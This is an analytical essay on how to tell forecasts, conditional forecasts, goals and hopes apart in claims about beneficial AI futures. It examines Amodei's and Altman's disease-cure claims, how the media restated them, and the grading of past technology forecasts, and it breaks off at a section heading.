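# Telling conditional hopes apart from forecasts in claims about beneficial AI futures

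## What separates a forecast, a conditional forecast, a goal and a hope

Companies and researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe good futures that the technology could bring, such as cures for major diseases or a tutor for every student. Sometimes they are making a forecast, which means they think the thing will happen. Often they are making a conditional statement about what would follow if AI became capable enough, or if people managed it well, without predicting whether either will happen. Readers often mistake a conditional statement for a forecast, and speakers do not always make clear which they mean.

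The end of most cancer is a useful example because the heads of two leading AI companies have talked about it in quite different ways. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists it among the things that might follow "powerful AI". He uses that term for AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and works on its own for days or weeks, in millions of copies. He writes that reductions of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases are possible. The examples below express a claim of that size as a forecast, a conditional forecast, a goal and a hope, with invented dates and probabilities.

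| Type | The promise | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | By the end of 2036 the cancer death rate will be at least 95% below its 2026 level (probability 70%). | A higher death rate at the end of 2036, or little change by the early 2030s |
| Conditional forecast | If powerful AI exists by the end of 2028, there is an 80% chance of that same fall by the end of 2036. | Powerful AI by 2028, and no such fall by 2036 |
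| Goal | We will try to bring about that fall by the end of 2036. | No money, staff or plan behind the attempt |
| Hope | If we develop AI wisely, it could end most cancer. | Proof that AI could not do it even in good conditions |

A forecast says that something will happen by a given date, with a stated or implied probability, and events can show it to be wrong. One example is a forecast that cancer death rates will fall by 95% in the ten years to 2036, which would take an average fall of about 26% a year. By Amodei's figure, rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and ten more years at that pace would bring them down by about 18%. People can see well before 2036 that rates aren't falling fast enough, although a late breakthrough could still make the forecast come true. A single miss would not show that the forecaster reasoned badly, since anyone who gives 70% expects to be wrong three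 times in ten, so judging a forecaster takes a run of forecasts.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a named condition holds. It does not include an estimate of how likely that condition is. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the conditional forecast in the table is neither right nor wrong, much as a bet on a cancelled match is void. Critics can dispute the link between condition and outcome, for example by arguing that clinical trials take too long for new cures to reach patients by 2036. But the possibility that powerful AI will arrive late or never is not an objection to the forecast.

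A goal is an outcome that someone says they will try to reach. Missing it is a failure, but doesn't make the original statement false. The statement would be false if nobody tried. A goal also implies little about probability, because people can sensibly pursue outcomes they expect to miss. It becomes a commitment when the person who set it undertakes to meet it and faces some consequence for failing, such as a penalty payment. That consequence gives outsiders some reason to think the person believes the goal is within reach.

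The last row of the table is a conditional hope, a statement that a good outcome would follow if some condition held. It gives no probability for the condition and no account of how the condition would come about. "If we develop AI wisely" is so loose that hardly any event could count against the sentence. If cancer is still common in 2050, a defender can reply that people did not develop AI wisely. Adding a definite condition, a date and a probability for the outcome would turn the sentence into a conditional forecast that could be tested against events.

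### Being sure of the conditional and doubtful of the outcome

Let X be the condition (powerful AI exists by the end of 2028) and Y the outcome (the 95% fall by the end of 2036). P(Y|X) is the probability of Y given that X holds. Y can come about with X or without it, so its total probability is the sum of the two routes:

P(Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) + P(Y|not X)P(not X)

Suppose someone gives the outcome an 80% chance if powerful AI arrives in time, gives that arrival a 20% chance, and gives the outcome a 5% chance otherwise. Then:

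P(Y) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20

This person is confident of the conditional and still thinks, at odds of four to one, that the outcome will not happen. (The 5% is probably generous, given a trend of 2% a year.)

With the same numbers, disagreement about P(X) matters more than disagreement about P(Y|X). Raising P(Y|X) from 0.8 to 1, which would make the cure certain once powerful AI exists, moves P(Y) only from 0.20 to 0.24. Raising P(X) from 0.2 to 0.6 moves it to 0.50. A convincing case that AI could end most cancer may therefore barely change the probability that it will. Real scenarios usually depend on several conditions, which adds terms to the sum but doesn't change this point.

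Most of what Amodei argues about biology in the 2024 essay concerns P(Y|X), so a reader can accept that argument and still put P(X) at 0.2. The essay describes a world in which "everything goes right". Amodei says only that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, then asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years afterwards. His "basic prediction" is that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into those 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drives much of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

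### Why hope has no minimum probability

Many philosophers distinguish hope from optimism, although in everyday speech "hope" often means optimism. On the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), hoping for something means wanting it and believing it is possible but not certain. R. S. Downie (1963) held that people can hope for improbable outcomes, but not for ones that are certain or merely logically possible. J. P. Day (1969) required only that the hoper give the wanted outcome some probability, "however small". An optimist, by contrast, thinks the wanted outcome is more likely than not.

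The account sets no minimum probability for hope because a patient can know the odds exactly, expect to die, and still hope for a miraculous cure. Any threshold, whether one in ten or one in a thousand, would exclude somebody who plainly hopes. A person can hope for an end to cancer whether they put P(Y) at 0.20 or 0.002. Someone who hears the hope learns that the speaker wants the outcome and thinks it possible, but not how likely the speaker thinks it is.

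Critics of the standard account mostly think it leaves something out, since two people can want the same outcome and give it the same odds, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Adrienne Martin adds that hopeful people treat the chances, whatever they are, as good enough to act on. Nearly all the rival views still allow hope for something extremely improbable. Philosophers disagree more about whether a hope needs a certain probability to be *rational*. Darrel Moellendorf thinks it does, according to the encyclopedia. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf concludes that people may hope only where they have adequate reasons, and that hoping can be good without being required.

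A claim can be a hope without being flawed. Amodei's essay openly expresses some hopes, including that today's children will grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy or smallpox. A funder can reasonably back research that has a 5% chance of ending a disease, and may need such a hope to keep going. Hopes cause problems when people use them in place of forecasts, as a government would if it planned its 2040 health budget on the assumption that cancer care would cost almost nothing.

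### Three questions about the future

Futures studies sorts such claims into types of scenario, where a scenario is a description of a course of events. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) classifies scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. Each of these questions has two types of scenario under it, which *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) explains in turn.

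Forecasts and what-if scenarios both address "what will happen". A forecast follows the most likely development, while a what-if scenario traces what follows from a specified event. A what-if scenario is in effect a conditional forecast, and its author need not think it the most likely development. Two other types address "what can happen": external scenarios, about factors beyond the user's control, and strategic scenarios, about the possible consequences of the user's own decisions. Preserving and transforming scenarios address how to reach a target. Preserving scenarios reach it by adjusting present arrangements, and transforming scenarios are for cases where those arrangements prevent it from being reached. Transforming scenarios usually use backcasting, which means starting from the chosen future and working backwards to the steps it requires.

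Optimistic writing about AI includes claims about what will happen, what can happen and how to reach a target. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world; Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) reproduces the passage. Both are dated statements about what will happen, though "may" makes the second hard to score. That September, Altman made a claim about what can happen when he wrote that if AI stayed on its expected trajectory, then "maybe" with 10 gigawatts of computing power it could figure out how to cure cancer. The post, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes, also sets a goal of building a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every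 week. The physician Emilia Javorsky addresses how to reach a target in *AI vs Cancer*. She asks where AI really speeds up cancer research and what researchers, policymakers and funders need to do next, and ends with a roadmap.

Confusion starts when a reader mistakes an account of what can happen, or of how to reach a target, for a forecast. Scenarios have long had this problem. Demos Helsinki's *Learning about the future through scenarios* describes how planners used to offer a best case, a worst case and a business-as-usual case. People easily mistook the middle case for a prediction and acted on it, which pushed events in that direction.

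Readers can make the same error with what-if scenarios, even though these fall under the first question. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to show where population, production and resource use were heading if nothing profound changed. Many took it as a plain prediction, and when the prediction seemed to fail, interest in futures methods dropped for a time. Goeminne and Mutombo attribute the distrust largely to a misreading of the model's purpose. They also warn that most scenarios in practice mix the three modes of thinking, so it often makes more sense to classify a text sentence by sentence than as a whole.

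### How a claim changes type as people repeat it

The Independent quoted Altman's sentence accurately, but dropped his "maybe" when introducing it, saying he had "predicted" that AI with 10 gigawatts of computing power could reach a level that would solve some of the world's biggest problems.

Amodei's claim has changed more, partly because he has restated it himself. In November 2026 Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying in it that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This is a forecast because it gives an outcome and a date, with "I think" as a mild hedge. In the 2024 essay, the timeline starts when powerful AI arrives, so the new claim fits the essay only if powerful AI is already here or very close. The new claim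 leaves out the essay's assumption that powerful AI arrives, as if P(X) were about 1. Amodei went on to say that "if we do this right" an age of miracles could follow, but it isn't clear whether he meant that condition to cover the diseases and the date as well. The founders' letter to the same investors makes a weaker claim, describing AI as "potentially curing" such diseases.

Some retellings then strengthened the claim, and others weakened it. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reproduces a social media post with 2.45 million views in which Amodei predicts that the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years", with no "I think" or "if". The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) presents the prediction as a promise. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases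 within 10 years*, softens "will be relics" to "could help cure", a far easier claim to defend. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) also uses "could", but notes that the timeline in the 2024 essay depended on powerful AI emerging.

People who argue over such a claim need to know which version they are discussing. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, responded to the video by calling cures for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years impossible. If he is right, the forecast is wrong, and any hope with the same deadline can't be fulfilled. His objection doesn't rule out a hope without a deadline or the letter's claim, which is qualified by "potentially".

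The type of claim also matters for policy. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology, describes how the promise of curing cancer works as an argument against caution: if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. That conclusion needs at least a rough probability that the cure will come and that delay would postpone it, and a conditional hope provides neither. When the condition is "if we do this right", going more slowly might be part of doing it right, in which case delay could make the cure more likely.

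## Splitting an optimistic claim into outcome, condition, date and confidence

The quickest way to tell what type of claim someone is making is to write down its parts before asking whether it is true. Seven entries cover most claims about AI:

- Outcome: what would be different in the world, in terms that someone could check
- Condition: what the speaker says must be true first
- Clock: the date or event from which the speaker counts
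- Deadline: when the speaker expects the outcome
- Verb: "will", "should", "could", "may", or a phrase that does the same job
- Confidence: a probability, or a word such as "likely" or "guess"
- Actor: whoever would have to bring the outcome about

When a speaker doesn't give an outcome, condition, date or confidence level, it is best to leave that entry blank. Readers tend to fill gaps with whatever seems reasonable, such as taking "soon" to mean ten years, and then judge a claim the speaker didn't make. The completed entries usually show what type of claim it is. A claim that a checkable outcome will happen by a deadline is a forecast, or a conditional forecast if it depends on a definite condition. If an actor commits to trying to bring the outcome about, the claim is a goal. A claim with only a "could" and a vague condition is a conditional hope, even if the speaker calls it a prediction.

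*Machines of Loving Grace* makes a "basic prediction" that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. The condition is that powerful AI exists, and the deadline falls 5 to 10 years after it arrives. The outcome is harder to record, because nobody can observe how much progress human biologists would have made without AI. Anyone who wants to score the prediction therefore has to use the list of expected advances that follows it, which includes a fall in cancer deaths. Some of those advances couldn't be scored on time either. Amodei expects the human lifespan to double, for example, but admits in a footnote that people might achieve this by the deadline and not know it yet.

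Amodei's verbs also change. He first guesses that powerful AI "could" speed up major discoveries at least tenfold. A few paragraphs later, his basic prediction is that AI "will allow us" to compress the progress, and in the next sentence "we will" make it. "Could" describes what AI is capable of, while "we will" also assumes that people take the opportunity. When a text makes the same claim at several strengths, it seems fairest to record them all and hold the author to the one he presents as his considered view. Here that is the basic prediction. Amodei gives no probability for it, and calling it a prediction implies only that he thinks it more likely than not, which could mean 55% or 95%.

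### The claims in "Machines of Loving Grace"

The table classifies the essay's basic prediction and some of its other claims. All of them depend on powerful AI arriving and on everything going right.

| Claim | Amodei's wording | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | "my basic prediction" | Conditional forecast |
| Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | "seem possible" | Conditional hope |
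| About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years | "a reasonable timeline" | Conditional forecast, loosely held |
| Poor countries become much healthier than rich countries are today | "a good goal" | Goal, proposed for others to adopt |
| Poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year | "a dream scenario" | Conditional hope |
| Liberal democracy and political stability win out | "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" | Hope, with a hint of the odds |

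"If everything goes right" could excuse almost any failure, so a reader has to decide how much it covers. Suppose powerful AI arrives in 2027, but cancer deaths have only halved by 2037 because clinical trials were slow. That would count against Amodei's prediction, because he considers trials at length and allows about a year for each drug. A war or an AI that escaped human control would not count against it, since he sets such risks aside at the start. On this reading, the phrase excuses disasters but not ordinary delays, so the biology claim stays testable.

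Amodei's wording gets weaker as his essay moves from laboratories to economies and governments. He is less confident about AI's effect on growth and inequality than about its ability to invent technologies, because economies involve more human constraints. He sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He hopes for an AI-led triumph of democracy, but he doubts that it is likely and calls for people to fight for it. Someone who remembers only the essay's hopeful tone might report this hope as a prediction.

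In the essay's passage on poor countries, "maybe 50%" is a share of the benefits, not the probability that they arrive, for which Amodei gives no figure. He also writes that 20% annual growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, while China's figure was roughly $13,000 when he wrote. So even the dream scenario takes the full ten years, and longer if the population grows.

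Readers disagreed about whether Amodei's essay was a prediction, in exchanges that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *AI #86*. The disagreement began with a footnote in which Amodei defends his "tame" picture partly on the grounds that society can absorb only so much change at once. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied that people should state what they think is likely rather than what would be good for society. He thought some of the tame statements, including those about growth, were probably inaccurate as predictions. Another reader answered that the essay described what a good future would look like and did not try to predict.

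Splitting the claims settles part of Barnett's disagreement with Amodei. Amodei describes the biology claim as a prediction, so Barnett can hold him to it. The growth figure isn't a prediction, since Amodei writes that it is "not what happens by default". But calling 20% a dream implies that he thinks much faster growth is unlikely, and Barnett can dispute that. Mowshowitz also thought that Amodei was predicting how fast things could go, and that an author who means something else needs to be very clear about it.

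### The assumption that AI stays under human control

Amodei's essay is conditional on powerful AI being aligned, meaning that it does what people want, and on humans remaining in charge of it. Mowshowitz's main objection is that the essay doesn't explain how anyone achieved this. He expects that by default nobody will, so he warns readers not to take the essay as a baseline for what will happen.

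He also thinks the essay relies on an unstated mixture of solutions to the problem, some of which rule each other out. He would be very surprised if the world had powerful AI for five or more years while its economy stayed roughly normal and AI didn't become much more capable still. Amodei does give a reason on this last point, though only in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks factors such as the speed of experiments will limit the effect.

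Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, put the objection more harshly. He compared the essay to admiring the light shows people could put on if they could shape nuclear explosions at will. In his view, control is the hard part, and Amodei is in effect forecasting enormous progress in controlling AI without showing where it would come from. Mowshowitz thought the analogy went too far but was apt.

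In Amodei's defense, he sets the question aside openly. He writes near the start that he is describing the case where everything goes right, and later that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". Mowshowitz accepts that the assumption is explicit, and calls the essay a great exercise for readers who keep track of it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defended the essay as a necessary answer to the question of what future people are fighting for, but granted that it wasn't the best reading for someone drafting laws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's January 2026 essay as a sequel, written to detail the dangers of AI and provoke a public debate.

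That reply clears Amodei of hiding the condition and means a disaster caused by AI would not refute the biology claim. It doesn't establish how likely the condition is, and estimates differ widely. Critch put the chance that nobody solves the control problem at 25%, and Mowshowitz is clearly much more pessimistic.

The reply also works only if the outcome is equally likely however people keep control, which seems doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two ways to keep control. People might allow AI to do only closely supervised work, which gives the fall in cancer deaths a 20% chance within ten years, or they might learn to trust it to run laboratories alone, which gives an 80% chance. If the two ways are equally likely, the chance of the outcome given control is 50%. If close supervision is nine times as likely, the chance is 26%. So the missing explanation of how people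 keep control affects P(Y|X) as well as P(X), and the essay's claims about biology depend heavily on AI that designs and runs experiments with little help.

### How the disease claim changed between the essay and the investor video

Amodei restated the disease claim several times before the November 2026 video for investors, and its condition changed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026) recalls an interview with the American programme *60 Minutes* in which he spoke of medical progress becoming ten times faster if AI could work alongside top scientists. On 23 September 2026 he commented on a discovery made with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he wrote that curing most diseases in the next 5 to 10 years sounded hard but might happen if researchers used AI at every stage of biomedical research.

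| | Essay, October 2024 | Post, September 2026 | Video, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | Powerful AI exists and everything goes right | Researchers use AI at every stage | None in the same sentence |
| Clock | Starts when powerful AI arrives | Starts now | Starts now |
| Deadline | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years | "less than a decade" |
| Scope | Different aims for each disease | Most diseases | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness |
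| Confidence | From "seem possible" to "probably" | Might happen | "will be", with "I think" |

The deadline has moved less than it seems. In the essay, Amodei imagines his list of advances coming true 7 to 12 years later, or between late 2031 and late 2036 counting from October 2024. He describes this as in line with an aggressive AI timeline. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in late 2036, so he now expects what was the aggressive case in 2024. Two years of rapid progress in AI could justify that change, and he could reasonably drop his condition if it has been met. But the sentence in the video doesn't show whether he thinks powerful AI has arrived.

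The scope changed more. As EconoTimes points out, the essay has a separate, qualified aim for each of the four diseases. Amodei wrote that rare and difficult cancers might persist. He expected people to prevent Alzheimer's but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse, which would leave many people who already had it still ill. Heart disease fell under "most other ailments", for which he expected better treatment. He thought most mental illness could probably be cured, but that conditions involving the structure of the brain would be harder. The video calls all four "relics of the past", which could mean that a disease no longer exists, like smallpox, or that doctors rarely see it, like scurvy. The claim about heart disease changed most, because Amodei had expected only better treatment.

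Shortly afterwards Amodei attached "if we do this right" to his hope for an age of miracles, and he may well have meant it to cover the diseases too. In the words Constantin quotes, he speaks of problems that have eluded humanity "for millennia", and the founders' letter to the same investors uses that phrase about diseases. If so, the video makes a conditional claim, though the condition is so vague that the claim is closer to a hope than a forecast. On a literal reading, the diseases "will be" gone regardless, and the condition applies only to the age of miracles. Since the wording allows both readings, a fair record would include the two sentences together.

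Many people never heard the condition "if we do this right", because most of the attention went to one short part of a video that lasts around 42 minutes. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) transcribes a clip that was circulating on the day the video was released. The clip goes from "less than a decade" to Amodei's belief that the company which "gets the risks right" will earn society's trust, and it doesn't include "if we do this right". It still links the benefits to safety, but as a reason to trust a company rather than as a condition for the cures.

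Investors could find weaker versions in writing. On its website for the share offering, Anthropic writes "If managed well, it could" bring cures for major diseases within reach, which is a conditional hope with no date. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the founders' letter from the prospectus, which makes a claim of intermediate strength. The founders believe that AI "will profoundly accelerate" progress in medicine, "potentially curing" a list of diseases that leaves out mental illness. They are just as careful about what Claude has already done, writing that it discovered a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

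The written documents give less detail about what managing AI well involves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. If he is right, the defence that Amodei openly sets the question aside is weaker for the prospectus than for the 2024 essay.

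### What the headlines kept and what they dropped

Many of the headlines were milder than what Amodei said in the video. In 凤凰网's headline, the diseases "may" become history within ten years. Shrivastav phrases the headline as a question, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, and writes in the summary that AI "could help eliminate" them. TechSpot's "will eliminate" was closer to Amodei's verb.

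Most of these reports kept the ten-year timeframe but dropped the condition, leaving claims like "AI could cure cancer within a decade". This sounds like a forecast because it has a date. But if cancer is still common in 2036, the claim will still be defensible, because something can be possible and not happen. The softer verb makes the claim harder to refute but no more informative. Keeping both "will" and the condition would have told readers more.

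A single article can contain two different claims. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) uses "could cure" in the headline and "could help cure" in the summary. The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026), about an earlier post, does the same. The second claim is weaker because AI could help cure a disease just by handling the paperwork for one clinical trial, and by that standard much of what AI companies hope for in medicine has already begun.

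Some coverage also mentions the risks, which is better but still leaves out the condition. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* sets Amodei's medical hopes beside his warnings about misuse and loss of human control. In his essay, the good outcomes depend on avoiding the bad ones, but a reader of the article could take them as separate pieces of news.

Shrivastav also attributes the ten-year claim to Amodei "and other tech leaders". The only other leader in 凤凰网's report is Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, who made the much weaker claim that AI might help people beat cancer within our lifetimes.

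### Applying the procedure to Sam Altman and Rene Haas

Haas's claim has no condition, is hedged with "might", and has a deadline that could be fifty or more years away. The seven entries also don't cover whether the outcome would happen without AI. Amodei thinks that human science, at its current pace, would eliminate most cancer this century. If death rates fell by 2% a year from 2026 to 2100, the total fall would be about 78%. Whether that counts as beating cancer depends on the definition, but Haas could be right even if AI made little difference. In the formula for P(Y), this means that the probability of the outcome without the condition is high.

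Sam Altman's claims have different gaps from Amodei's. His claim about novel insights in 2026, from the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, has a calendar deadline, the end of the year, and no condition. "Likely" puts the probability above half. That makes the claim a forecast, and a plainer one than anything in the table of Amodei's claims. It has also come true, as Claude's discovery of the molecular machine shows. But the outcome is vague. "Novel insights" covers everything from a small improvement in a laboratory method to a new theory of physics, so a correct forecast shows only a little about Altman's judgment.

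His next sentence, about robots in 2027, gives a date but little else. Robots have welded cars for decades, so he would need to define the outcome before anyone could tell whether it is new. The sentence looks like part of a timetable, but it makes almost no prediction because its verb is "may".

Altman's September 2025 post about curing cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power is a conditional hope with no deadline. The outcome is less than a cure, because figuring out how to cure cancer comes before testing the treatment, making it and getting it to patients. Altman gives two conditions. The one about computing power is more definite, and the factory he wanted to build would supply 10 gigawatts in ten weeks. The other, that AI stays on its trajectory, is much harder to check because he doesn't say in that sentence what the trajectory is.

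Amodei's 2024 essay describes mostly definite outcomes, but it dates them from the arrival of powerful AI, which may not have happened yet. Altman's 2025 essay gives definite years but describes the outcomes loosely. Both essays can seem more precise than they are. To test them, a critic would have to ask Amodei when powerful AI arrived or will arrive, and ask Altman for an example of an insight or a robot that wouldn't count.

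## What past technology forecasts got wrong, and what they left out

Once a claim about AI has a checkable outcome and a date, readers can ask how often similar claims have come true. Researchers have graded several large collections of old technology forecasts, and in most of them between a third and a half came true roughly on time. Forecasts about computers did much better, but those about how technology would affect people did worse, which matters because the promised benefits of AI are effects on people.

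### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list. He asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each item independently from 1 to 5, where 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet" and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

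*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

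Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were right. In every other field, the share was about 50% or lower. The Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists health among these other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the trend continued. Chip makers later planned around shared roadmaps, which probably helped it continue.

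Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would probably have endorsed "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. He considers a milder reading, that they gave most items a probability of perhaps 65% to 90%, but rejects it because of a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, they must have given each of the 100 items a probability above 83%.

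The argument is good but not conclusive, because the probabilities of items on different lists could have overlapped, with those on the main list only more likely on average. Even then, Kahn and Wiener would have expected well over half of their 100 innovations to happen, so they look overconfident either way, though it is harder to tell by how much.

They subtitled the book a framework for speculation and wrote that it was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, so they might reply that they weren't forecasting. But Muehlhauser points out that the book contains hundreds of statements that most naturally read as predictions. The disclaimer can cover the book's scenarios, but a statement that something is "very likely" by a given date is a forecast.

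### Why forecasts of effects do worse

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

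The nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, fits this pattern. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to find and score their predictions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) gives the scores for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with separate scores for those about what technology could do. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the scores for predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

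| Writer | Correct about the technology | Correct about its interaction with the economy or culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did better on the technology, although some of the numbers are small and the table leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

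*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Only 18% of the economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of the technology forecasts. Part of that difference may come from the methods, since about half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did worse overall than trend analysis.

The effects of a technology are harder to forecast than the technology itself because they also depend on what people do with it. The futurist Patrick Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap telephone lines would become, but he concluded that homes would have many of them, and people bought mobile phones instead. Similarly, a forecast about technology, such as "AI will design an effective cancer drug," can come true even if a forecast about its effect, such as "cancer deaths will fall by 95%," does not.

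### How Ray Kurzweil can score 86% or 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. That figure is based on 147 predictions, of which 115 were counted as "correct" and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they were off by a year or two. One sceptic graded the Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, had cited in support of the 86%. Only 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to grade (7%) had come true as written. Counting three doubtful cases as true raises the total to 7 of 62 (11%).

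Differences between the lists may explain some of the gap, but much of it comes from how generously each grader reads a prediction. A generous grader gives credit if a device exists somewhere or arrives soon after the deadline, while a strict one requires the whole prediction to come true on time. The strict grader also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Dixon 10%, and declined to score several other futurists because their predictions were too vague.

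Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy fails on either standard. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. Anyone alive at that point could expect to live indefinitely. The actual gain at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. So Kurzweil started from a figure that was too high and then assumed it would rise. By 2016 he expected the turning point by 2029, so in 15 years his forecast date had moved 18 years later.

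Karnofsky judges Kurzweil's record less harshly, placing it somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He relies on two projects in which volunteers graded predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They graded about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, they graded 52% false, and the false or weakly false predictions together outnumbered the true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

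Karnofsky is kinder still to two of the science fiction writers. Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's result is impressive because many of the predictions weren't obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly predicted that cars would hover a foot or two off the ground. Karnofsky argues more broadly that graders should separate whether forecasters were overconfident from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but did acceptably at making such predictions.

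That distinction seems right, but Karnofsky's percentages are somewhat generous. They leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and if those count as failures, the scores fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. He was also arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI more seriously, so he had a reason to prefer a favourable reading. A different grader might also give different scores. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score some of Asimov's predictions. Its scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, but were generally harsher.

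Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from the records of past forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others are precise, but nobody kept the data needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a 50% success rate could mean excellent judgment or gross overconfidence. They also had little incentive to be accurate, since most had no plan to check the results (AI companies' dated targets can at least be checked).

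His most damaging objection, I think, would be the lack of a baseline.

A grader can't tell skill from a list of safe predictions unless they know how likely each event looked at the time. A forecaster can score well by predicting only that the world's population will exceed five billion. Contradictory predictions cause a similar problem. Karnofsky was impressed by Heinlein's prediction that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found that Heinlein had elsewhere predicted that cancer, the common cold and tooth decay would all be conquered.

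### Forecasts that were wrong and forecasts that were late

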